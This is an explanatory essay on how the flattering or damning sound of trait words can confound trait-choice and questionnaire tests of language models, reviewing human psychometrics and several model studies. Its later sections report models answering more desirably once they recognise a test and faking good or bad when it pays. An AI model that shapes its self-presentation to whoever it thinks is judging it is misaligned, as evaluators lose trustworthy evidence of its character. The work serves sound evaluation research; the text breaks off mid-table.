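# Social desirability of trait names as a confound in trait-choice tests of language models

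## How trait-choice tests work and why their wording matters

A trait-choice test is a way to measure the character of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester offers the model two trait words and has it adopt or name one. Repeating this over many pairs ranks the words by how often the model picks them, and researchers read the ranking as a description of the model's character.

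Suppose a model has to choose between "honest" and "manipulative" to describe itself, and it picks "honest". It may do so because it tends to tell the truth, or because "honest" is a compliment and "manipulative" is an insult, and it leans towards compliments when describing itself. A model that routinely misled its users could pick "honest" for the second reason, so we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

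A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A model that corrects its users' mistakes about tax law, history and their own code has a disposition to correct people, whether users call it honest, blunt or pedantic. Those words differ in their evaluative loading (or valence), which is the praise or blame a word carries in addition to what it describes.

Social desirability is how good or bad people judge a trait to be, and researchers usually measure it by averaging many ratings. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, collected ratings of statements from a personality questionnaire, on a scale from 1 (very undesirable in an adult person) to 9 (very desirable). "Respect others" averaged 9.00, "Don't talk a lot" 4.98 and "Cut others to pieces" 1.00. (Their raters were themselves two language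 models, standing in for people.)

### The Open Character Training procedure

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example of a trait-choice test. Character training is the part of a chatbot's training that shapes its manner and apparent values, rather than its skills. The researchers trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on eleven personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one, and used the test to see what the training had changed.

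Each trial of their test starts with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant about to talk with a human by text, and that it must choose one of two traits and respond in that manner for the whole conversation. The researchers draw the two traits, which are single words such as "pedantic" and "supportive", at random from a list of 144. The prompt adds that the model need not state or justify its choice, since that would be "jarring and confusing" for the other person.

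Next, the researchers give the model a message chosen at random from WildChat, a public collection of messages that real people sent to a chatbot. The message has nothing to do with the two words and might be a request such as help with a cover letter. The model replies, and a second language model, GLM 4.5 Air, judges from the reply which of the two traits the first model adopted. That word gets a win and the other gets a loss.

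Maiya and colleagues collected 25,000 replies and judgments in this way. A list of 144 words allows 10,296 different pairs, so each pair came up two or three times on average, and each word appeared in roughly 350 comparisons. Lambert (2025), a co-author, compares the method to a tournament of head-to-head matches in *Opening the black box of character training*, an account of the work for a wider audience.

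The test then converts the wins and losses into Elo scores. Elo is a rating system from chess that raises or lowers each competitor's score depending on whom it beats and loses to. Only the gap between two scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 600 points means that the higher-rated side wins about 97% of the time, a figure that *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) calculates for a similar test that uses tasks instead of traits.

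Lambert expected tests of this sort to become common practice, and others have already used this one. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) ran it on nine models from leading developers, with the same 144 words and the same judge. Each model went through 10,256 trials, about one for every possible pair of words.

Both teams acknowledge that relying on a model as judge may introduce bias. Maiya and colleagues add that it may introduce circularity. This is a concrete concern because their judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the sample replies from which their trained models learned the personas.

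How positive or negative the trait names sound could also affect the judge's decision. Many replies to a request about a cover letter will be competent and polite without clearly showing either trait. If the judge must label such a reply "wise" or "arrogant", it will probably pick "wise", whichever trait the first model chose. The ranking could therefore favour desirable traits even if the first model had no preference for them.

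### Three ways of asking

Maiya and colleagues ran the test with three versions of the instruction to see how stable the results were, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The model was told to choose whichever trait it "would most like to adopt", whichever "feels most like you", or one "randomly". These are quite different tasks, even though the instructions look similar.

The phrase "would most like to adopt" refers to an aspiration. A very impatient person could honestly answer "patient" because they wish they were. Under this wording, a pull towards desirable words is arguably part of what the tester asked for. It becomes a problem when someone reads the resulting ranking as a record of how the model behaves. The study's main chart also uses this wording.

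Of the three wordings, "feels most like you" is the closest to an ordinary personality questionnaire. It asks what the respondent is like, so a flattering answer is a distortion in the ordinary sense.

Under the "randomly" instruction, the model should show no preference. If it followed the instruction perfectly and the judge read its replies perfectly, every word would win about half its contests and all the scores would be close to the neutral value of 1000. Any spread beyond chance must then come from a preference that the instruction failed to suppress, or from the judge's errors. This makes the version a useful check on how persistent a preference is, but it doesn't identify the preference, since either a habit of writing methodically or a habit of favouring nice words could persist despite the instruction.

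### The word list

Maiya and colleagues describe the 144 words as a broad but incomplete picture of interaction styles. The list includes neither "honest" nor "manipulative", so the example at the start is more extreme than most of the choices the models faced. Still, going by ordinary usage, not ratings, many of the words are compliments, such as "wise", "ethical", "loving", "empathetic", "respectful" and "creative", or criticisms, such as "arrogant", "foolish", "sycophantic", "credulous" and "impatient". Others are fairly neutral, such as "formal", "casual", "technical", "literal", "abstract" and "historical". A few, such as "organic" and "universal", are hard to picture as ways of answering, and it isn't obvious what a judge would look for.

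Because the pairs are random, a model may have to choose between "formal" and "casual" in one trial and between "wise" and "foolish" in the next. A researcher could learn something about the model's style from the first choice, but it's hard to imagine a model choosing "foolish" in the second without special training or instructions.

The list also contains words that describe much the same behaviour with different amounts of approval.

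| What the model does | Kinder word on the list | Harsher word on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Attends closely to small details | precise | pedantic |
| Says things without softening them | direct | blunt |
| Acts without much planning | spontaneous | impulsive |
| Writes at length | elaborate | verbose |
| Challenges what the user says | questioning | argumentative |
| Goes along with the user | agreeable | sycophantic |

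If a model scores high on "precise" and low on "pedantic", it may attend to detail in moderation, or it may attend to detail a great deal and avoid the insulting word for it. The first reading has some support, because the harsher word in each row usually describes slightly more than the kinder one. A pedant is precise past the point of usefulness, and a sycophant flatters as well as agrees. Because the same word both describes and blames, its evaluative loading is hard to remove.

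### How a problem of self-report comes back

Maiya and colleagues present their test as a way to avoid the problems of self-report questionnaires, in which a model describes itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) documented such problems in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave personality questionnaires to 12 chatbot models, then gave the same models tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in studies of people, and chance would give 50%. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed their tendency to give in to a user's opinion.

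Because questionnaires built for humans may cover the wrong things, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers were very consistent but barely matched how 151 human raters judged the models' replies (an average correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The match was best for wordiness, at 0.40, but was −0.14 for caution, even though the raters could see clear differences in how cautious the models were. Contreras suggests that training attaches more approval to caution than to wordiness, so models describe themselves as careful however they behave. This is only a hypothesis, but it raises the same concern as the words "honest" and "manipulative" do.

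Most self-report questionnaires use a rating-scale (Likert) format, in which the respondent rates each statement separately. For example, the respondent might rate "Am the life of the party" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). A respondent can give a 7 to every flattering statement. In a forced-choice format, the respondent must choose between two or more statements, or rank them. For example, the respondent might choose whether "Am the life of the party" or "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" is more accurate. Okada and colleagues paired these two statements because their desirability ratings were almost identical, 6.47 and 6.45, so neither choice is clearly more flattering.

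A trait-choice test is a forced-choice test in which the model also has to act on its answer. This is why Maiya and colleagues speak of "revealed" preferences, a term from economics for what people show by choosing, in contrast to the "stated" preferences they report. Wang and colleagues defend the same label for their own test by pointing out that a model must carry out whichever task it picks. That seems fair, and requiring the model to act is a real improvement on a questionnaire, where it only has to answer.

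But the two tests offer different kinds of options. Wang and colleagues offered tasks, such as sorting a short list or a long one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes another design, in which a model facing a dilemma chooses between two actions and the researchers then work out which values the chosen action supports. The stated version of that test asks only which of two named values is more important to uphold. In the trait-choice test, the model acts on its choice, as in a revealed-preference test, but it chooses between two bare words, as in a stated one. The model can therefore see the praise or blame each word carries when it chooses. Acting on the choice also requires very little of the model, since an "ethical" reply about a cover letter may look much like any other.

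Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that is judged good rather than the one that describes the respondent. Okada and colleagues point out that respondents can still do this in a forced-choice test unless the options are carefully matched for desirability. Random pairs from a list that includes both "wise" and "foolish" are not matched in this way.

A little algebra shows why more data would not help. As a simplification, suppose that each word's Elo score *R* is the sum of a part *c*, which comes from the model's disposition, and a part *s*, which comes from the word's evaluative loading. The odds that word A beats word B depend only on the gap between their scores:

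*R*(A) − *R*(B) = [*c*(A) − *c*(B)] + [*s*(A) − *s*(B)]

Another 25,000 judgments would measure the left-hand side more precisely but would not show how much each term on the right contributes. The effect of option order is easier to remove. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured options in certain positions, so they shuffled the order on every trial, estimated the bias and subtracted it. Shuffling cannot remove the desirability of a word like "wise", because it stays with the word in every position. Testers can instead use desirability matching, which pairs words with equal loading so that the second bracket is zero.

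The problem is milder for the comparison that Maiya and colleagues cared about most, between a model's scores before and after character training. If the loading has the same effect both times, *s* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But the training may change that effect. Training a model to be malicious, for example, could weaken or reverse its general lean towards flattering words, which would lower the scores of all those words, including words for behaviour that the training didn't change. Most of what Krishna and colleagues report is rankings of finished models, which involve no subtraction that could cancel *s*. Their nine models largely favoured the same traits, but a shared bias towards well-regarded words could also produce that agreement.

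## Why a model might choose the better-sounding trait

A model could choose "honest" over "manipulative" for at least five reasons, only one of which is that it tends to tell the truth.

### Five explanations of one choice

The simplest explanation is that the trait's name sounds positive. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and a model could pick up from it a habit of describing itself in flattering words. It could then choose "honest" without having any particular tendency towards honesty.

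A model might also present itself well because it infers that someone is testing it. People rarely ask a chatbot to pick one of two traits and not say which it picked, as the prompt used by Maiya and colleagues does. A capable model could notice this and choose the trait that makes it look better. Unlike a general habit of choosing favourable words, this behaviour depends on who the model thinks is asking.

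Another possibility is that the model endorses honesty as a standard but doesn't always meet it. In people, approving of a trait doesn't always go with claiming to have it. *Desirability Judgments and Self-Reports as Predictors of Social Behavior* (1967), a report from the testing organisation ETS, compared people's self-descriptions with their judgments of what is desirable on five personality scales. The two were generally unrelated, with a few striking exceptions, and showed very different patterns of correlation with how much people conformed in behavioural tests.

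The model may really be disposed to honesty, which is plausible because developers put a lot of work into making their models honest.

Finally, the model may ignore the instruction and reply as it usually does, without choosing either trait. The judge would then pick whichever word fits the reply better. That verdict would still be some evidence of the model's usual disposition, but not of a preference between the two words, and any bias the judge has towards nicer words would affect it.

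Words like "infers" and "endorses" can suggest more about a model's inner life than these explanations need. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use trait terms to mean systematic patterns of response and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. All five explanations still work with this meaning, because they predict different response patterns when the tester changes the wording or the setting.

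For example, the tester could offer "blunt" and "persuasive" instead of "honest" and "manipulative". The behaviours are roughly the same, but now "persuasive" sounds better than "blunt".

| Explanation | Expected choice between "blunt" and "persuasive" | Another change that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The word's loading | "Persuasive" | Making the prompt look less like a test has no effect |
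| Good self-presentation on a test | "Persuasive" | Making the prompt look less like a test weakens the preference |
| Honesty as a standard | "Blunt" | Asking what "feels most like you", not what the model "would most like to adopt", may weaken the preference |
| A disposition to honesty | "Blunt" | The model is also honest in tasks that mention no traits |
| No choice | Whichever word fits the usual reply | Showing the two words only to the judge leaves the verdicts unchanged |

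The last check is probably the easiest to run. If the judge reaches the same verdicts when the model has never seen the trait names, the model wasn't choosing between those names.

Honesty as a standard is harder to separate from honesty as a disposition. A model that falls short of its standard but claims to meet it would answer "honest" under both instructions, so the tester would have to look at its behavior. The word swap is also imperfect, because bluntness suggests tactlessness as well as honesty, and an honest, considerate model might have a good reason to avoid it.

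These explanations can also be true together. A model could be fairly honest and still prefer flattering words, and it would then be useful to ask how much each contributes to its choices.

### A simple model of the choice

The earlier algebra divided a word's score into a part *c*, from the model's disposition, and a part *s*, from the word's evaluative loading. It helps to divide *s* further, into how desirable the word is and how strongly desirability affects the model. Let *D* be the word's rated desirability, on a scale where zero is neutral, and let *w* be the weight that desirability has in the model's choices. Then:

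ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = [*c*(A) − *c*(B)] + *w*[*D*(A) − *D*(B)]

*P*(A) is the probability that A wins, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive values favour A. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points, so this is the same kind of model as before in different units. If *w* is 0, desirability has no effect, and if *w* is 1, a one-point advantage in desirability has the same effect as a one-point advantage in disposition.

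The following numbers are invented, with *w* set to 1.

| Desirability of A and B | Difference in disposition | Log-odds | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and −2.2 | None | 4.7 | 99% |
| 2.5 and −2.2 | 1 towards B | 3.7 | 98% |
| 2.5 and 2.2 | None | 0.3 | 57% |
| 2.5 and 2.2 | 1 towards B | −0.7 | 33% |

A disposition of 1 towards B is enough to change the model's usual choice when the two words are similarly desirable. If they were equally desirable, the model would choose B 73% of the time. But when A is a compliment and B is an insult, the same disposition only lowers the rate at which the model chooses A from 99% to about 98%. The model would need a disposition of 4.7 towards B to choose each word half the time.

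This affects how much a tester can learn from a single answer. Suppose the tester thinks there's a 50% chance that the model has no lean between the two behaviours and a 50% chance that it leans towards B by 1. If the model picks A when the choice is between the compliment and the insult, the tester should raise the probability of "no lean" to only 50.4%. If it picks A when the choice is between the two similar words, the tester should raise it to 63%.

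The model assumes that a point of desirability has the same effect anywhere on the scale, but a language model might avoid insults much more strongly than it seeks compliments. The model also has no term for the judge's errors. Finally, *c* includes the effect of endorsing honesty as a standard, because a language model that endorses honesty chooses according to the behaviour rather than the word. Even a perfect estimate of *c* could therefore overstate how honestly the language model behaves.

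Both the trait word's connotation and the model's tendency to present itself well contribute to *w*. A general habit of choosing favorable words should keep *w* about the same across settings, while self-presentation should raise it when the model infers that it is being tested.

### When disposition and desirability coincide

If a tester collects desirability ratings for all 144 words and finds that they rise with the words' Elo scores, the slope of that relationship would not measure *w* alone. A good model's dispositions should also rise with desirability, because it should be more respectful than arrogant and more patient than impatient.

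Take the extreme case, in which each disposition is exactly proportional to the word's desirability, so that *c* = *kD*. The equation becomes:

ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = (*k* + *w*)[*D*(A) − *D*(B)]

The tester can now estimate only the sum of *k* and *w*. A model with *k* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1 chooses desirable words mainly because they describe it, while a model with *k* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.9 chooses them mainly because they're flattering. Both models have the same odds for every pair of words, so the tester couldn't tell them apart with any number of trials.

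Choices alone don't determine *w* even when the match is imperfect, because each word has its own unknown *c*. The tester also needs outside evidence about how the model behaves.

Even evidence of the model's conduct may not be enough if the model behaves well in every area. Its observed conduct would then be strongly correlated with the desirability of the words, and a statistical analysis couldn't determine which of them explained the choices. The informative words are the ones that don't fit this correlation, such as an unflattering name for something the model does all the time.

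Character training makes this overlap more likely because it can teach behaviour and self-description from the same source. Maiya and colleagues start by writing about ten first-person statements for each persona. One statement for "flourishing", a persona that puts humanity's wellbeing first, includes "I am not afraid to be direct and honest with humans". A teacher model follows these statements while answering prompts, and the model in training learns to prefer the teacher's replies to its own, which mostly teaches it behaviour.

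In the next stage, the model writes about itself. It responds to ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography covering its character, beliefs and values, and it holds conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then train the model on 10,000 of these reflections and 2,000 conversations. If the finished model picks "honest", it may have learned to do so from the examples of honest replies or from the descriptions of itself. Comparing its trait choices and behavior after each stage could help separate these two influences.

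The results before training suggest that desirability doesn't fully explain the models' choices. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.44, which is low if all three were mainly choosing the traits that sounded most flattering. Qwen more often chose methodical and formal traits, while Llama more often chose colloquial ones. When the prompt asked which trait it would most like to adopt, Gemma's top trait was "anxious", which most people wouldn't consider a compliment.

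After the researchers trained all three models on the "loving" persona, the average correlation rose to 0.87 and the scores spread further apart. The models could all have become more loving. But "loving" is a very desirable persona, so they could also have learned to favor nice words more strongly in general.

### Whether people's desirable answers are biased or true

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people since the 1950s. In 1953 Allen Edwards asked one group of college students to rate the desirability of a set of traits, and a second group which traits described them. The more desirable the first group found a trait, the more often the second group claimed it, and the correlation was very high.

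Pedregon (2008), in *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, repeated the exercise with two newer personality questionnaires. She randomly divided 286 participants into four groups. One group rated how desirable the statements were, and the other three rated how true the statements were of themselves, of their friends and family, or of people in general. Desirability correlated at 0.86 and 0.81 with what people said about themselves, and at 0.83 and 0.80 with what they said about friends and family. For people in general, the correlations were below 0.45.

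Edwards concluded that people fake personality questionnaires mainly by describing themselves in desirable terms, and he designed a forced-choice questionnaire to prevent it. His correlation doesn't prove this, because honest answers would produce some correlation too. Most people probably are more kind than cruel, and they also think kindness is better. In the choice model, the people in his study had both a *k* and a *w*.

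Pedregon's result for people in general is hard to explain if the answers were simply true. Her participants were ordinary people, so if desirable traits were common among them, those traits should have been common among people in general. Either the participants rated themselves and their friends too favorably or they rated everyone else too harshly, and the correlations don't show which.

*Social Desirability in the Rural High School* (Traub, 1961), a thesis that reviews Edwards's early work, contains more evidence that the target matters. Edwards found the same positive correlation when people described someone they liked, but a negative one when they described someone they disliked. So people's choices depend partly on how they feel about the person, not only on a general preference for pleasant words.

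Traub also covers an objection from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who pointed out that desirability ratings are averages and can hide large differences between individuals. Rosen found that people's self-descriptions often correlated weakly with their own ideas of what was desirable, even though the correlation was high for the group. Edwards's finding shows which statements people tend to claim, but not which individuals exaggerate.

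Edwards's method is easy to apply to a trait-choice test, which also compares words with one another. A tester can check whether the words a model chooses most often are the ones that people rate as highly desirable. Messick's objection applies only in part. The ratings are still averages over people who may disagree, but the choices come from repeated trials of one model rather than from many respondents.

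The dispute in psychology soon turned to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire. *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles*, another ETS report, describes the controversy that began when some researchers interpreted the MMPI's two main dimensions as styles of answering. One was desirability and the other was acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. Block (1965), in *The challenge of response sets*, defended the dimensions as real differences in personality, which would mean that people who deny being miserable may be answering accurately.

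McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, checked the self-reports of 215 adults, aged 27 to 89, against ratings by their spouses. They also used the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which is meant to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) explain that such scales list things that are desirable but rare or undesirable but common. Someone who claims all of the first and denies all of the second seems unlikely to be describing themselves accurately.

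If such a scale measures only bias, using it to correct the self-reports should make them correlate more strongly with the spouses' ratings. Suppose, for example, that half the variation in self-reports comes from a real trait and half from bias, while half the variation in spouse ratings comes from the same trait and half from unrelated error. The correlation between the two would be 0.50, and removing the bias would raise it to 0.71.

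McCrae and Costa found that the correction did not improve agreement and lowered it for many traits, which suggests that it was removing accurate information. People with high desirability scores also reported much less neuroticism, a tendency to feel distress (a correlation of −0.49). McCrae and Costa interpreted this to mean that many of these people really were better adjusted.

In *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019) questioned whether spouse ratings are an unbiased check on self-reports, since people may also want to describe their partner favorably. Suppose the spouse ratings in the invented example contained the same bias as the self-reports instead of unrelated error. The two would then agree perfectly, and removing the bias from the self-reports alone would lower the correlation to 0.71, even though the self-reports had become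 more accurate. A fall in agreement therefore doesn't prove that the correction removed accurate information about the trait.

In one study, 70 couples completed personality questionnaires, with one partner describing themselves and the other describing that partner. Both also completed the Marlowe–Crowne social desirability scale about themselves. The researchers concluded that socially desirable responding affected the spouse ratings as well as the self-reports. The sample was small and recruited mostly through one firm. Partners may also resemble each other, so one partner's desirability score could be related to the other's real personality even if the ratings were unbiased.

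Another limit on McCrae and Costa's result, which they acknowledged, is that their participants were anonymous volunteers with little reason to lie. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues cite an experiment by Topping and O'Gorman (1997) in which telling people to "fake good" lowered the agreement between their self-reports and other people's ratings of them.

### How the arguments apply to a model trained to be good

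The claim that desirable answers are often true is in one way stronger for language models than for people, most of whom were never trained specifically to be respectful, patient assistants. If a developer has trained a model this way with any success, "respectful" is probably a fair description of it. But the same training may teach the model to call itself respectful even when it isn't. Training can therefore make the answer more likely to be true but less useful as evidence, because models that behave badly would give it too.

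McCrae and Costa's warning about correction also applies here. If a tester subtracts everything in a model's scores that rises with desirability, this removes *k* along with *w*, and a model with good character will look more neutral than it is. Desirability matching has a similar problem. In the extreme case where *c* = *kD*, a model would choose evenly between any two equally desirable words, however good its character. Matched pairs can show which good traits a model favours over others, but they provide little evidence of whether it favours good traits over bad ones.

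The judge has a role similar to the spouse's, and the objection about shared bias is probably more serious here. In Maiya and colleagues' study, the judge also wrote the models' training replies, and it had learned from human writing full of praise and blame. If it shares a model's preference for nice words, their agreement would make the test seem more informative about the model than it is. Human judges would avoid some of this problem, though they too share ideas about which traits are good.

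It isn't clear what would count as an anonymous volunteer among language models. Developers often train models on ratings of their replies, so being judged may be part of their ordinary situation. A job applicant might be a closer comparison. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* reports tests of two groups of army officer trainees, 57 and 62 people, when they applied to their programme and again three years later. The trainees generally scored higher on desirability scales as applicants, but those who scored high relative to the others the first time tended to do so again the second time.

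That suggests a mixture of bias and real differences, and Leising and colleagues think most judgments of people contain both. If models behaved similarly, a comparison between two of them could still be valid as long as both scores were inflated by about the same amount.

Perinelli (2026) describes the question as still open for people. That study followed 2,648 people over six yearly surveys and found that their rank order on a desirability scale was very stable, as one would expect of a personality trait. Stability is much weaker evidence of a trait in a language model, because a finished model's parameters don't change between tests. A habit of choosing flattering words could therefore be just as stable as a disposition to behave well.

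### Self-deception and impression management

Paulhus divided socially desirable responding into impression management and self-deception in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). Impression management is presenting oneself well to an audience, usually on purpose. Self-deception is describing oneself too positively and believing the description.

Paulhus tested this division in two studies with 511 undergraduates, using factor analysis, which finds groups of measures that rise and fall together. The common desirability scales fell into two main groups, which fitted the two components. In another study, scores rose most between anonymous and public answers on the scales most closely tied to impression management.

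Paulhus later developed a questionnaire that measures both self-deception and impression management. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives an example item for each. "I am a completely rational person" measures self-deception, since someone could sincerely agree with it and be wrong. "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" measures impression management, since a person who denies it probably knows the denial is false.

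The explanation that a model infers it is being tested corresponds to impression management. A tester can't offer a model anonymity in the usual sense, but can compare prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like ordinary use. If the lean towards desirable words is weaker in ordinary use, impression management probably accounts for part of it. If nothing changes, the model may not be managing impressions, or it may treat every conversation as one that could be graded.

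Self-deception fits language models less well, because it isn't obvious that a model has beliefs about itself that could be mistaken. A model could still show the same behaviour, describing itself too favourably whatever the setting or apparent reader. This could happen because some trait names sound better than others, or because the model's self-descriptions reflect its standards rather than its conduct.

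Traits can also be favourable in different ways. According to *Socially Desirable Responding*, the Paulhus Lab's overview of its research, later versions of the theory divide both components into agentic and communal forms. Agentic traits concern competence and strength, and communal traits concern getting on with others. In the trait-choice test, "decisive" is closer to the agentic kind and "supportive" to the communal kind. Chatbots may have learned to avoid boasting while still presenting themselves as kind. If so, *w* would be larger for communal praise, and a single desirability rating for each word would not capture the difference.

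Paulhus recommended controlling for impression management in personality questionnaires, but not for self-deception. One reason to do this with people is that an overly positive self-view can be part of someone's personality, so controlling for it would remove something the questionnaire is meant to measure. That reason is weaker for a trait-choice test. If the tester wants to know whether a model misleads its users, a model that always calls itself honest is a problem whether or not it adjusts its answers to an audience.

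## Evidence that language models favour desirable answers

Researchers have looked for socially desirable responding in language models by making a test easier or harder to recognise and checking whether the answers change. Most used questionnaires, so their results are only indirect evidence about trait-choice tests.

### One question at a time or twenty together

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. People generally approve of high scores on four of the traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness) and of low scores on the fifth, neuroticism.

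The researchers varied how many questions a model saw at once, and they started a new conversation for each batch. A single question could come from anywhere, but twenty together are clearly a personality test. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows:

| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty together | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
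| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people differ on a trait. The average change was 1.20 SDs, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it.

The researchers compared all eight models using batches of one and ten. The shift was 1.06 SDs for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. It was between 0.18 and 0.37 for text-davinci-002, PaLM 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2. Larger and newer models generally shifted more.

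GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 were also better at recognising the test. Given five questions, they identified it as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to questions asked one at a time became about as desirable as when it was given five together. This is stronger evidence that recognition matters, because the number of questions stayed the same.

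A longer list might also make a model agree with more statements, regardless of their content. To check this, the researchers used a version in which agreeing with a statement always lowered the trait score. For example, agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" lowered the extraversion score, so a model that only agreed more would have looked less extraverted. GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.54 SDs instead of 1.22.

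A habit of agreeing may not explain even this reduction. When every statement counted in favour of its trait, the shift was 1.15 SDs, about the same as with the usual mixture of statements. If agreement had inflated the result, the shift for the mixture should have fallen between the shifts for all-favourable and all-reversed statements. The reversed statements also contained negations, which could have weakened the effect because language models sometimes handle them badly.

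Shuffling the questions, paraphrasing them and changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference to the shift, so it doesn't seem to depend on question order or on GPT-4 having memorised a famous questionnaire.

These controls still don't show whether GPT-4's answers to single questions or its answers to longer lists describe it better. Its single-question answers were close to the midpoint of 3 on several traits. A chatbot asked whether it is the life of the party may pick the middle because the question barely applies to it, while a longer list may lead it to describe a complete character. In that case, the character would still be flattering, but the single-question answers wouldn't be an honest baseline for measuring how much flattery distorts the others.

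O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a clearer case of the same problem. Four OpenAI models answered four health questionnaires as a random member of the public. They received the questions either separately or together. In 14 of the 16 model-questionnaire combinations, the answers were significantly healthier when the model received the whole questionnaire at once. GPT-4o mini's score on a 21-point anxiety scale, for example, fell from 15.8 to 7.7.

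The average for the general population is about 3, so the more desirable answer was also the more realistic one. All 14 shifts brought the scores closer to published averages. O'Malley treats those averages only as a rough guide, because the prompt didn't specify which population the person came from. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini shifted in the opposite direction, reporting more drinking when it was given the whole alcohol questionnaire.

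### Later questionnaires and newer models

Okada and colleagues also found consistently large effects of desirability on rating-scale questionnaires in nine models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports a different kind of bias, a lean towards one end of the scale regardless of what the statement said. Across 56 models, including GPT-5.4, this lean accounted for between 81% and 90% of the variation between models on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, compared with 9–16% in people. Once this lean was separated out, the models clustered near the midpoint of each trait.

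Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability can't explain why a model leans towards agreeing or disagreeing with everything, because it would instead make the model look more agreeable and less neurotic. If all the models favoured flattering answers equally, the effect wouldn't show up in these percentages, but it would move the whole group away from the midpoint, and the group stayed close to it.

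This seems to conflict with Salecha and colleagues' finding, but Meyer and colleagues presented each statement in a separate conversation. GPT-4 also gave fairly neutral answers in that format. A model may favour desirable answers more strongly when it is given a whole test than when it is given one statement. A trait-choice prompt offers only two words, but the instruction is to choose a personality, so it is probably more like a recognisable test than an isolated statement.

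In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, a newer model, GPT-5, scored more desirably than people on four of the Big Five traits but not on extraversion. It averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. It also scored higher on openness and agreeableness. Its extraversion score was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18 and well below GPT-3.5's 3.78. A general preference for desirable answers should have raised extraversion too.

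In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, eleven questionnaires in Russian. One questionnaire contained a "lie scale", which has the same purpose as the Marlowe–Crowne scale. Eighteen models had elevated scores on it. The exceptions were GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 and two versions of gpt-oss.

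Scales like this are hard to interpret for a chatbot, because a chatbot that denies ever laughing at a dirty joke may be right. Almost all the models also scored high on neuroticism, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent preference for desirable answers.

### When a job or a court case depends on the answers

A model that recognises a test can infer that someone may be judging it, but not what the judge wants. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) put seven models in situations where making a good or a bad impression would benefit them. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5.

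The researchers measured three traits that people generally dislike: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for personal gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsivity and a lack of empathy). For each trait, a model read about 1,000 descriptions of everyday situations and chose one of four responses to each, rather than choosing between trait names. Two responses fitted someone high in the trait and two fitted someone low in it. The model's score was the percentage of its choices that were high-trait responses.

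At baseline, the prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge, score or share them. The other prompts described a situation without telling the model how to answer:

- In the job setting, a good impression could win a post at a psychological treatment centre. A bad one could help the model get a senior post restructuring an organisation, with decisions that would hurt employees.
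- In the court setting, a good impression could support a move to lighter custody. A bad one could lead to treatment instead of harsh punishment after a serious incident.

Compared with the private baseline, the scores changed in these directions:

| Situation | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Job, good impression pays | Lower in most models | Lower in all seven |
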